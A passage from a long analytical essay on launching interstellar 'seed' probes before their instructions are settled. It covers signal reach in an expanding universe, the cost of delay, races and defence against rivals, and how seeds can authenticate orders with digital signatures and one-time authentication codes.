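A seed that has landed can build a receiver too large for it to have carried. Bailer-Jones cites a 2016 study by Philip Lubin that assumed an array of receivers equivalent to a single telescope 10 kilometres across. Such an array collects a million times more light than a 10-metre mirror, so an outpost seed in Andromeda could receive some 55,000 photons a second from the gigawatt laser alone. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* points out that if both ends build larger mirrors, the bit rate rises with the fourth power of the diameter, so mirrors ten times wider give a rate 10,000 times higher.

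This favours outposts and factories over markers, which can only use the antenna they brought. But a large receiver is the first thing an outpost builds without anyone's approval, and designers have to decide before launch how much of an asteroid it may use to build it.

A star can serve as a lens because its gravity bends passing light toward a line on the far side. For the Sun, that line begins about 550 times as far out as the Earth. Voyager 1 has covered less than a third of that distance in almost 50 years. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2013) reports calculations by the physicist Claudio Maccone for a radio link to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, using 12-metre antennas. With a relay at the Sun's focus, 40 watts would give an almost error-free connection, and adding a second relay at Alpha Centauri's focus would reduce the power needed to less than a ten-thousandth of a watt.

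Each such relay can serve only the target exactly behind the star. To switch to a target one degree away in the sky, a relay at the Sun's minimum distance would have to move sideways by almost ten times the Earth–Sun distance. Home can't easily serve a hundred billion stars this way. An ordinary laser has a similar problem, since pointing it at each star for just one second would take about 3,200 years.

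The astronomer Michael Gillon's solution, as Centauri Dreams describes it, is for probes to communicate only with their neighbours and pass information from star to star. Each system then needs a few lenses, and the network keeps the information even if the civilization that started it collapses. Seeds would also benefit because nearby outposts could store the instructions and keep repeating them for late arrivals long after home had stopped transmitting.

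Relaying messages also takes longer than sending them directly, because a chain of neighbouring stars rarely forms a straight line. If the path to the far edge of the galaxy were 5 per cent longer than the direct route, the instructions would arrive 3,750 years later. In the earlier example, the seed's wait would grow from 242 years to about 4,000, four times the limit for a direct signal. Relays also give a rival more places to insert a false message.

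Home could avoid the problem of weak signals by sending the instructions on a second craft. Armstrong and Sandberg note that DNA can store about 10²¹ bits per gram, so even a very small courier could carry more than any of these lasers would deliver in a thousand years. If the courier flies at the same speed as the seed and leaves T years later, it arrives T years later, whatever the distance. A direct signal would arrive somewhat sooner, especially at distant targets. The courier needs no giant receiver and no transmitter that runs for tens of thousands of years, but Home would need a second launch to every target.

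### How far light can follow in an expanding universe

Over billions of years, the expansion of space changes the race between a probe and the message sent after it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses *comoving distance*, which is the ordinary distance between two places divided by the scale factor. The scale factor is a measure of how much space has stretched. It is 1 today and will be 2 when distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. A galaxy that moves away from us only because space is expanding therefore stays at the same comoving distance.

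As space stretches, light takes longer and longer to cover each comoving light-year. In the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, the total comoving distance it can cover is finite. A signal sent today can never get beyond galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls everything inside this limit the affectable universe. The galaxies at its edge have a redshift of about 1.8, so their light reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) describes them as just now passing out of reach.

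Expansion also slows a coasting seed. Its momentum falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor, so it gradually comes to rest relative to the galaxies around it. A seed can make up for this by stopping at galaxies and accelerating again. Ord shows that if it stops often enough to average, say, 80 per cent of light speed, it gets 80 per cent as far as light.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far a coasting probe gets after one launch. The table below gives their results in billions of light-years, next to the reach of a seed that keeps restoring its speed. The figure for light, 15.4 billion light-years, comes from *Space races*. It is lower than Ord's because *Space races* assumes slightly different values for the contents and expansion rate of the universe.

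| Launch speed | Reach when coasting | Reach when re-accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.8c | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| 0.99c | 13.3 | 15.2 |

Stops needn't be frequent. *Space races* reports that at 0.5c, one stop every billion years brings almost the full benefit.

The coasting figure for 0.99c can be checked from the seed's momentum, which at launch is 7.02 times its mass times the speed of light. When the scale factor has grown to a, the seed's speed as a fraction of light speed is 7.02/√(7.02² + a²). In about 33 billion years, when space has stretched sevenfold, the seed will have slowed to about 0.71c. Its comoving reach is its speed divided by the scale factor, summed over all future time. That reach is 2.1 billion light-years less than light's with Armstrong and Sandberg's values and 2.3 billion less with Ord's. A seed that re-accelerates at every stop and averages 0.99c falls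 short by only 1 per cent of 16.5 billion light-years, or 165 million.

Because of these shortfalls, instructions sent late can still reach distant seeds. Light's reach shrinks by about one light-year per year, so a signal sent after 10,000 years of reflection falls about 10,000 light-years short of one sent on launch day. Even the re-accelerating seeds stop 165 million light-years short of the limit for light sent on launch day, so the later signal still overtakes every seed. The senders could deliberate for roughly 165 million years before the furthest seeds began to fall out of reach.

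Faster seeds reduce this margin. The longest suggested duration for the long reflection is a million years. Instructions sent after that long would miss the most distant seeds only if those seeds averaged more than about 0.99994c, and dust and fuel make such speeds very hard to reach. If the reflection takes centuries or millennia, the expansion of the universe is no reason for those at home to hurry.

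All this assumes that the seeds can receive messages in flight. If a re-accelerating seed averages 0.99c and can receive only at its final destination, 15 billion light-years away, home would have to transmit between roughly 150 million and 1.5 billion years after launch. A message sent before then would arrive ahead of the seed, while one sent later would never reach the destination. A seed that stops along the way could build a receiver at its first stop, but if that stop were 300 million light-years out, home would still have to be transmitting three million years after launch. For the most distant targets, either the seeds must pick up the message in flight or something must repeat it for longer than any institution has ever lasted. Couriers would also work, since leaving a thousand years late shortens a courier's reach by only about a thousand light-years.

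The limits could shift if dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, changes with time. Galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) hint that it does. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reviews tests of this signal. None traced it to a single dataset, but its strength depends on which data are used. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find evidence that dark energy is weakening, and one model they examine favours a future in which the universe may eventually collapse. But in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated 20 observers in a universe with constant dark energy, and one of them measured values consistent with DESI's only because matter is spread unevenly.

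Ord explains that if the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit to how far light could eventually travel. Every signal would then eventually overtake every coasting seed. If the universe collapsed instead, signals and seeds would face the same deadline. In each of these futures, signals would still be faster than seeds, and a few thousand years of reflection would take up a negligible part of the time available.

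### Instructions without reports

Instructions can reach the edge of the affectable universe, but no answer can return from there. Ord gives 8.2 billion light-years as the greatest distance from which anything sent out now could return or report. A seed travelling that far at close to light speed uses up half of light's remaining reach, and its report uses up the other half on the way back. A sphere of that radius contains only an eighth of the volume that light could reach, or about 2 billion of the roughly 20 billion galaxies.

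Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how many messages can pass between home and a colony after the colonists arrive, counting each direction separately. If light can reach a distance R and the colonists travel at an average fraction v of light speed, the greatest distance that allows n messages is vR/(1 + nv). Colonists who travel near light speed can send one message home from up to about R/2. They can send a message and receive a reply only within about R/3, or 5.5 billion light-years, which encloses less than 4 per cent of the volume they can reach. Slower colonists reach less of the universe, but they can send a message home from a larger share of the volume they settle. If they average 26 per cent of light speed, that share is half.

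The expansion of the universe restricts communication much less over short distances. Our galaxy and its closest companions are bound together by gravity, so expansion never separates them and they can exchange messages for as long as both ends survive. For the nearest large galaxy outside this group, about 6 million light-years away, Olson puts the limit at around 2,770 messages. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, the limit is about 70.

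The plan needs only one-way communication, because the seed doesn't have to report home before it receives its instructions. Forethought warns that settlements far enough away will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre, which limits later corrections. A galaxy now 8.2 billion light-years away can receive anything home sends in roughly the next 12 billion years. That leaves plenty of time to revise the instructions, but beyond about this distance home would have to revise them without ever learning what the seed had found or done.

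A seed can acknowledge its orders while it is in flight. Suppose it averages 0.99c and home sends the instructions 1,000 years after launch. The seed receives them 99,000 light-years out, and its acknowledgement reaches home 199,000 years after launch. If home replies with a correction, the next acknowledgement arrives about 40 million years after launch, which is 199 times as long. The expansion of the universe allows one more exchange after that, so home can confirm at most three sets of orders, even with perfect equipment. Home will never see what a seed then does in a galaxy more than 8.2 billion light-years away.

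## What early seeds gain over waiting

A civilization can send instructions to almost any seed after launch, so it could launch first and decide on the instructions later. Whether it should depends on how much it would lose by waiting, which is very little unless someone else wants the same stars.

### The cost of delay in an empty universe

Without rivals, a civilization that delays launching while it thinks loses little more than the galaxies that move out of reach in the meantime. The distance that light sent now can reach, 16.5 billion light-years, shrinks by about one light-year a year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about one part in five billion, the same figure that Ord (2020) gives in *The Precipice*. That comes to about four galaxies a year, but Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters.

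Christiano's billionth a year is five times higher, but he was guessing at value rather than measuring volume.

Stars also use up fuel while people at home decide what to do. The Sun turns about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass into light each year. If a future civilization could use only the fuel that stars burn anyway, the yearly loss would be closer to one part in 10 billion of the usable fuel, because a star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years. Most seeds wouldn't prevent this loss. Markers and outposts don't stop a star from burning, and a factory could save the energy only through the kind of large-scale engineering that the plan is supposed to postpone.

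If everything in reach is worth 1 when people use it well, waiting T years leaves 1 − LT, where L is the share lost per year. Sending seeds first leaves 1 − p, where p is the added chance that the seeds ruin everything, for instance by filling the galaxies with something terrible before the instructions arrive. Seeds are better only if p is smaller than LT. The table gives LT for three reflection periods.

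| Reflection period | Limit at the rate of cosmic expansion | Limit at Christiano's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 years | 2 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million years | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If waiting 1,000 years loses a millionth of the achievable value, launching seeds early is worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a machine that must work as intended for thousands of years. The limit is lower still if ruin is worse than nothing. For example, if ruin is as bad as success is good, failure loses twice as much value, so the tolerable risk halves.

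The limit doesn't loosen much if each failure ruins only one galaxy. If each seed independently has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining its galaxy, the home civilization should expect to lose a millionth of everything, exactly what it would have lost by waiting. So an unhurried civilization with no competitors should wait, unless it expects to reflect for about a million years.

### What a rival changes

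Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival takes half of everything while home reflects, and that launching seeds first would prevent this. Waiting then loses 5 per cent of everything on average, and the millionth lost to ordinary delay is negligible by comparison. Home should therefore accept an added risk of ruin of up to about 5 per cent to launch early, which is 50,000 times the earlier limit.

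The 10 per cent and the half are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half would justify a risk of one in 2,000.

Other assumptions in the example matter more, and they favour seeds. The example treats the rival's share as worthless and assumes that seeds always hold what they claim. If the rival would use the stars half as well as home would, and seeds keep their claims only half the time, the limit falls from 5 per cent to a little over 1 per cent. The example also assumes that launching seeds doesn't create the rival, but a country that sees its neighbour's seeds leave might send its own, with less care about what they do on arrival. Finally, the example compares seeds only with waiting unprotected. A treaty that kept everyone at home would remove the rival without adding any risk from seeds.

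How much we lose by waiting also depends on the kind of rival. Suppose equally fast aliens surround us and our frontiers would meet theirs a billion light-years out. If we leave 1,000 years late, the meeting line moves only 500 light-years closer, and we lose about 1.5 parts in a million of our volume. That is not much more than Christiano's figure for an empty universe. If such aliens are expected, *Space races* favours aiming for distances comparable to the typical spacing between civilizations, because nearer places are likely to be free but hold few resources, and somebody will probably have claimed the more distant ones. The aliens in this model affect the choice of targets much more than the date of departure.

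A rival from the same planet is different because its probes start from the same place. If they travel at the same speed but leave 1,000 years earlier, they arrive everywhere 1,000 years earlier. The case for seeds therefore rests mostly on such rivals.

Such a competitor might not need long. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* takes its title from an estimate that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch a probe to every reachable galaxy. Their design takes Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors, which power launchers that fire the probes without rockets. Each probe carries fuel only for braking, and its engine type limits its speed to about half light speed with fission, 0.8c with fusion and 0.99c with antimatter. On arrival the probe copies itself, and the copies go on to the other stars in that galaxy. According to *Space races*, they considered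 payloads of 500 tonnes, 30 grams and less than a millionth of a gram. Their most pessimistic estimate for launching everything was 11,000 years. The scheme was meant to show that intergalactic settlement is possible, not to forecast how fast anyone would do it.

Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI and the long-term future, describes how a short lead could be decisive even inside the solar system. If one country's robotic industry doubles 12 times in a year, it grows 4,096-fold. By the time a country one year behind has the same technology, the leader's robots could already be on the Moon and all the asteroids. The second country couldn't push them off because the leader would have so much more industry.

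The forum participant who expected fast probes to come before moral answers concluded that anyone who delays in this sort of race loses. Everyone therefore launches as soon as the probes are ready, with values that more thought would have changed. The race would also use up most of the computing power that people might have spent on thinking.

Seeds are meant to prevent rushed values, but they don't free any computers for philosophy until the race is over. The participant also saw a case for waiting. If only a very narrow range of futures is good, one probe with the right values could be worth more than a trillion with rushed ones. A civilization that believed this might give up most of the cosmos to protect a small part of it from its own mistakes.

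### How a race would go

*Space races* models two groups that set out from the same place at the same time. Both can turn matter into energy with no losses. A group that makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and spends the rest on launching them reaches a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²).

Suppose a group needs 60 per cent of its matter to build its probes, which fly at 0.8c. A group with twice the resources can build the same number of probes from 30 per cent of its matter and launch them at 0.95c. The richer group reaches every target first, arriving about 200 years earlier at a star 1,000 light-years away.

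The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there. If the richer group finds out, it can do the same and still win, though it may have to give up some other targets for a while. So the poorer group does best to keep its plans secret or leave early without telling anyone. In the example above, a head start of more than 200 years would win it the star. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use seeds as a substitute for trust, because the side with the most to gain from launching early also has the most reason to hide it.

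Physical limits on speed, such as collisions with dust, eventually take away the richer group's advantage. Once both groups fly as fast as the dust allows, they can only send more probes, or riskier ones, and hope that one gets through first.

A group can also win by stopping to collect more resources. In one example from the same report, Group 1 spends 80 per cent of a solar system's resources on reaching a destination 200 light-years away, flying at 0.83c and arriving after 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 0.55c, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. Instead it settles nearby stars, uses their resources to launch a much faster probe, and arrives after 214 years. The detour works only if gathering the resources takes between 7 and 40 years.

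The more cautious kinds of seed would do badly against such a rival. A marker or an outpost stays at the nearby star it reaches, while a rival's probe uses a similar star to launch the next stage. Home might keep the stars its first seeds reached and lose nearly everything further out. Only factory seeds could compete over long distances, but they also do the most before their values arrive.

### What the frontier selects for

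Over many generations, competition might also change the settlers. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumed that seeds land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies and send out more seeds. In his model, nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever lands first in a system keeps it. Colonists have different values, and each colony is free to act on its own preferences.

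The colonies at the front must then be those that keep up the highest average speed. If any others could advance faster and still replace their losses, they would become the front. Hanson wrote the time between generations as

s + δ + x/v,

where s is the time a colony grows before it launches, δ the time needed to stop, x the length of the hop and v the speed of flight. The front advances by x in that time.

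Dormancy would slow a chain of seeds. Suppose seeds fly at half light speed in hops of 10 light-years and spend 40 years at each star, including the time it takes to stop. The formula then gives a front speed of 0.17c. If each seed also waited 1,000 years for instructions before sending out copies, the front would slow to less than 0.01c. To avoid this slowdown, home has to launch all the seeds itself, use much longer hops, or let seeds copy themselves first and go dormant only when no targets remain.

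In Hanson's model, high growth at the oases goes together with heavy losses of seeds on the way. At the leading edge, an average of just one seed from each colony survives to found another colony. Toughness is therefore extremely valuable, and a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up with the front and may leave large amounts of matter unused.

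Shulman argued that this threat is less serious than it looks for a civilization that cares about something besides expansion, because its other aims would slow it down only negligibly. He compared a civilization that wants to create happy lives with one that only wants to spread. Both would need self-copying probes that carry an AI, star maps and a huge store of technical information. An instruction to make good use of the resources at the end might add a billionth to that store and slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a gap that light crosses in less than four days. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

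He added that the probe need not carry the final aims. It could instead carry orders to obey later orders, which would follow behind the frontier. Under this plan, a seed loses almost no speed by being obedient.

Shulman's argument depends on the race ending. In an endless universe, even a difference of one trillionth would add up, and the faster civilization would eventually surround the slower one. But civilizations can reach only a limited part of the real universe, so selection has limited time to work. Digital copying with error correction should also keep the probes' goals from changing as genes do. Hanson replied that the strategy could work for a civilization patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else first and use its oases only after they have fallen well behind the front. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter thought self-control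 would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

Shulman's probes, though, keep working throughout and delay only the final use of the resources they take. His estimate doesn't cover a seed that stops building while a neighboring rival continues.

### Faster probes that leave later

Christiano pointed out that later, faster ships may overtake an early seed. Andrew Kennedy's *wait calculation* gives the point at which travellers should stop waiting for better engines. If speeds grow at a steady rate g, waiting another year shortens the trip by more than a year as long as the trip would take longer than 1/g years. Once the trip time falls to 1/g years, it is best to leave.

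In 2017, the astronomer René Heller extended the calculation to speeds near that of light. He found that the top speed of human vehicles had grown by about 4.7 per cent a year for two centuries. At that rate, waiting stops being useful once the trip can be made in about 20 years. Nearly all the journeys in this plan are much longer, so if engines are still improving that quickly, it is better to delay launching the seeds.

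*Space races* gives the general condition. A probe that leaves d years later still arrives first if

D(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

where D is the distance in light-years and v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds as fractions of light speed. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth a year's delay. Armstrong has put the same point more strongly: waiting a million years for another 0.1 per cent of speed would be worth it for all but the closest galaxies. He advised taking one's time and then going very fast.

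The advice to wait stops working near light speed, because later craft can't be much faster. If a seed flies to a star 100 light-years away at half the speed of light, a later craft travelling at nearly light speed could leave almost a century afterwards and still arrive first. If the seed flies at 0.99c, the later craft has to leave within about a year.

A craft at nearly light speed travels almost as fast as a message, so wherever a message would overtake a seed in flight, such a craft launched with the message would overtake it too. Seeds therefore save time only at places they reach before their instructions do. With a reflection period of 1,000 years and seeds travelling at 0.99c, those places are within 99,000 light-years. Beyond that distance, seeds serve home only as insurance in case such fast craft never become available or a rival gets them first.

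Even modest improvements in speed could make seeds pointless. In the opening example, a seed travels at 0.5c to a star 100 light-years away while people at home debate for 50 years. If they also spent those 50 years developing a craft that flies at 0.9c, then launched it with their conclusions on board, it would arrive 39 years before the seed. This would do little harm if both belonged to home, but the seed would have to recognise the people already there as its owners.

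A later probe might claim more of a galaxy than an earlier one without flying faster. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* criticises Armstrong and Sandberg's design because its probes do nothing for most of the journey. The post describes probes that gather matter and copy themselves in flight, so that a whole swarm reaches the target galaxy at once. If these leave 10,000 years after an inert probe and fly at the same speed, the inert probe arrives 10,000 years earlier (the post says 20,000). In that time its copies can spread no more than 10,000 light-years from where it landed, so in a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, the late swarm gets most of the stars.

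One reader objected that the probe would need a great deal of energy either to bring any matter it picked up to its own speed or to stop for it. The author accepted that the energy needed was huge but thought that stops could be rare enough to keep the average speed above 0.9c. Nobody has shown that copying in flight would work. If it did, home would need many seeds per galaxy to secure its claim, and the competing swarms would burn much of what they found as fuel. The author expects individual incentives to lead to this waste.

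### Holding a star against a rival who builds

Arriving first helps a seed only if it can keep what it reaches, and the settlement models mostly assume that it can. Hanson gives each oasis to the first seed to land and ignores differences in the resources needed to defend it. *Space races* treats claims as inviolable because a defender who can turn matter into energy could threaten to waste the resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then use up more than it gained.

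The threat to destroy a star system's resources suits a mature civilization better than a seed. A marker has no means of carrying it out. A factory might, but home would have to let it do something irreversible before sending it any instructions. The threat also doesn't deter an attacker who wants something other than resources.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes seed-like spacecraft that would carry an AI and tiny general-purpose robots, build up an industrial base, and construct an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. It argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, and any later trade or gifts would start from that first division. Early seeds would then be valuable to whoever sends them, and a powerful group with a temporary lead could use them to make that lead permanent.

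The AI researcher Beren Millidge has made the most detailed case for defence dominance, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented the analysis in 2026. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and all the technology that physics allows.

An attacker's lasers would give no warning and could deliver about 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would aim with information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moved at random in the meantime would be safe. Missiles flying near light speed could steer towards moving targets, but a defender who saw them launched at 0.9c would have more than 250,000 years to respond. A small push from the defender's laser would make them miss. Invasion ships would have to brake,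 and the glow of their engines would reveal them.

A prepared defender could therefore hold out using far fewer resources than the attacker would need. Wiblin concludes that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that a few million years of settlement could decide who owns the universe's resources.

A dormant seed lacks the advantages of that defender, who spreads across billions of moving habitats and watches the whole edge of its galaxy. Wiblin grants that such an attack could badly damage an early or naive civilization that gathers around fixed points, and a seed is smaller and more exposed than any civilization. Millidge also thinks the defender's advantage shrinks within a single galaxy. An attacker ten light-years away aims with information that is only 20 years out of date when the beam lands. Ignoring the star's gravity, a seed that changed its speed by 1 metre per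 second would have moved about 630,000 kilometres in that time, less than twice the distance to the Moon. Over five million years, the same change would carry it more than a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Warning times shrink as well. A ship that brakes at 1 g from 0.99c takes 6.8 years and 5.9 light-years to stop. Light from the start of the burn takes 5.9 years to reach the star, so the seed sees the ship only about 11 months before it arrives. If the ship then starts a factory that doubles every month, as in Shulman's example, one tonne of machinery becomes a thousand tonnes in ten months. An outpost with a fixed stock of equipment has to destroy the newcomer almost at once, or it will soon face a larger opponent.

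Home could let its seeds grow when they are threatened. At the same doubling rate, an outpost with 11 months of warning could grow about 2,000-fold before the ship landed, and it would have first choice of every asteroid. It could stay small as long as nobody came, which would largely reconcile defence with restraint.

But an outpost of this kind has all the abilities of a factory seed and may use them whenever it judges that an enemy is near. A supernova or a telescope fault might set it off, and so might a ship from home, because friendly and hostile ships brake in the same way. A seed with this much industry is also harder to restrain once it has started. The senders have to choose between seeds that a determined rival can push aside and seeds that are dangerous if they make a mistake, and no published design avoids this choice.

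People also disagree about defence dominance itself. A participant in a forum discussion about civilizations that only want to spread put its probability at about 80 per cent, because a small part of a system's resources might be enough to defend it against anything but a far larger attack. The same person noted that the most efficient structures around a star may be too big to dodge an attack, so defenders would have to do without them, and that weapons that could make stars explode or collapse, or deliberate vacuum decay, would also weaken the case for defence dominance. Some military theorists hold that space favours attack even without such weapons, because it offers defenders no cover or fortified ground and leaves them far from their bases.

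The 80 per cent figure is one person's guess about defenders who are free to use what they hold. If seeds had that chance of keeping their claims, the tolerable risk of ruin in the earlier example would fall from 5 per cent to 4. If dormancy cut the chance to 20 per cent, the tolerable risk would be about 1 per cent. With a rival present, the plan would still look better than waiting, but only if the seeds were very unlikely to go wrong.

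### Sleeping on purpose

One published idea makes inactivity the whole strategy. The aestivation hypothesis, which Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed to explain why we see no aliens, suggests that old civilizations have secured their resources and gone to sleep until the universe is colder. (Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation.)

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Empty space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In the very distant future it should be about 10³⁰ times colder, so the same energy would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. *Space races* argues from this figure that early conflict could waste nearly all the value of the universe by pushing people to use their resources too soon.

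If this were right, dormancy would lose nothing and might be the best use of a star for a very long time. A thousand years of reflection would be short compared with the wait that the people at home would want anyway. Early seeds would be useful as guards, keeping others from using up resources that the people at home meant to save.

Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of its entropy, roughly its accumulated disorder, only by sending heat into the cosmic background. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from maximum disorder and can absorb entropy directly. Using up one bit of the order left in that matter lets the computer erase one bit, whatever the temperature of the sky. A civilization can do this at any time, so it gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool.

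Under the reply's argument, sleeping brings no gain, but it brings no loss in itself either. Unused order can support the same number of erasures later, so a dormant seed loses only what its star and other natural processes waste in the meantime. The reply also leaves the problem of guarding the store unchanged. A sleeping civilization needs something that stays awake to deal with thieves, but it already knows what it wants the guard to protect, whereas a seed has to guard its star for owners who haven't yet decided what they want.

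## How a seed can tell genuine instructions from false ones

If a seed obeys any convincing message, anyone who can write one can control it. A forger would need only a transmitter to capture a defended star system that might otherwise take a war to conquer. If all the seeds accept the same proof of origin, one successful forgery could give the forger control of all of them.

A seed at a distant star can't quickly check an order with home, and a rival who can forge the order can probably forge the confirmation too. The seed could ignore signals that don't come from near the Sun, but a rival from its home planet can also transmit from there, so the message itself has to contain proof that it is genuine.

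### Signing a message

The standard proof is a *digital signature*. Home creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it builds into every seed. A seed needs only the public key to check that a signature was made with the private key.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, shows how this works. Home picks two secret primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key is 33 together with the exponent 3. The private key is the exponent 7, which home can work out because it knows the primes.

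1. Home runs its message through a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short number and gives an unrelated number if even one letter changes. Suppose the result is 4.
2. Home raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
3. Home transmits the message and the signature.
4. The seed hashes the message itself and gets 4. It then raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, so the seed accepts the message.

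If a rival changes the message, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. Making a new signature requires the private exponent, which anyone can find after factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, and no published method lets an ordinary computer factor those in a reasonable time.

Signatures work well for seeds because a seed holds no secret. A rival who captures one and takes it apart learns only the public key. One pair of keys works for any number of seeds, and a factory seed can pass the public key on to its copies.

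But a valid signature doesn't show that a message is current. If home sends instructions and later corrects them, a rival can record the first version and play it to seeds that arrive afterwards. Home can number its messages so that a seed refuses any older than the latest it has accepted. Numbering doesn't help a seed that never receives the correction, and a rival who jams the signal or controls a relay can block it.

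### When the mathematics fails

In principle, anyone can calculate the private key from the public one. Only the difficulty of the calculation protects the seeds, and a rival can work on it for the whole reflection period. Nobody has proved that any signature scheme in use is hard to break. Cryptographers trust schemes that many capable people have tried and failed to break.

That kind of trust can disappear suddenly. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI developers, announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of schemes designed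 to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. NIST (2026), the US institute behind those standards, also remains confident in them but considers it urgent to re-evaluate earlier projections given what AI can now do.

A signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers can still have weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, one such scheme. No system in everyday use depended on HAWK.

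These discoveries may be good news for anyone who has yet to choose a scheme. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks this is the best time for AI to become good at this work, because engineers are still choosing replacements for the older schemes and those that survive will deserve more confidence. He makes exceptions for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems and for "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse but public-key encryption is impossible. Seeds could still rely on signatures in Minicrypt, since such functions are enough to build them, but not if every function turned out to be easy to reverse.

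On Earth, the owners of a weakened system can replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. But the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns that signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It advises buyers to insist on spare memory and processing power for future algorithms and to plan to replace equipment where necessary. A seed could carry the spare capacity, but nobody can replace its hardware in flight.

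Home could send the seeds a new public key, signed with the old one. If it does so before a rival finds the flaw, no forgery sent later from the same place can overtake the update. But a rival closer to the seed has much longer to find it. Suppose the seed is 1,000 light-years from home and the rival has a transmitter 10 light-years from the seed. The rival could discover the flaw 980 years after home sent the new key, and its forgery would still arrive ten years before the key.

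Seeds could also require several signatures based on different mathematics. If three schemes each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing during the reflection period, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand. The failures probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a general advance in mathematics or AI could break several schemes at once. Home would also have to preserve three private keys, and if it lost any one of them, the seeds would no longer accept its instructions.

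### Codes that no computer can break

With a *one-time authentication code*, home and the seed share a secret before launch, and home uses it to compute a short tag for its message. The method goes back to Mark Wegman and Larry Carter, and its security doesn't depend on any calculation being hard. *Authentication in Quantum Networks* (2026) compares it to the one-time pad, a cipher that stays secure against unlimited computing power.

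The simplest version is

tag = a·m + b (mod p).

Here m is the message written as a number, p is a prime larger than any possible message, and a and b are secret random numbers smaller than p. "Mod p" means only the remainder after division by p is kept.

Suppose p = 101, a = 37 and b = 58. If the message is 25, then 37 × 25 + 58 = 983, which leaves a remainder of 74 when divided by p. Home sends 25 with the tag 74. The seed does the same calculation with its own copies of a and b, gets 74, and accepts the message.

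A rival who intercepts this pair may want the seed to accept 26 instead. The rival knows that 25a + b leaves a remainder of 74, but exactly one b fits each of the 101 possible values of a, so every a remains equally likely. The right tag for 26 is the remainder of 74 + a, so every tag is equally likely too. The rival can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of success. In general, the chance is at most 1/p. *Direct Proof of Security of Wegman-Carter Authentication with Partially Known Key* (2013) confirms that seeing one valid message and its tag doesn't raise a forger's chance above the chosen limit. If p is 2¹²⁷ − 1, the chance is less than one in 10³⁸.

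In this version, the secret has to be about twice as long as the message. Better versions need a secret that grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the message's length, according to *Authentication in Quantum Networks*. One of them cuts the message into blocks and multiplies each by a different power of a. With two secret numbers totaling 32 bytes, it could protect a two-megabyte text, roughly what the gigawatt laser could send to Andromeda in a year. A forger would have less than a one in 10³³ chance of success.

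Home must not use the same secrets a and b for two messages, because a rival could subtract one message's equation from the other's, find a, and then forge any message. *Equivocation-resistant multiparty digital signature for quantum networks* (2025) describes a way to authenticate several messages by keeping part of the secret and hiding each tag with a fresh random number. In the simple formula, this means keeping a and changing b for each message, so a seed with a thousand values of b could check a thousand messages.

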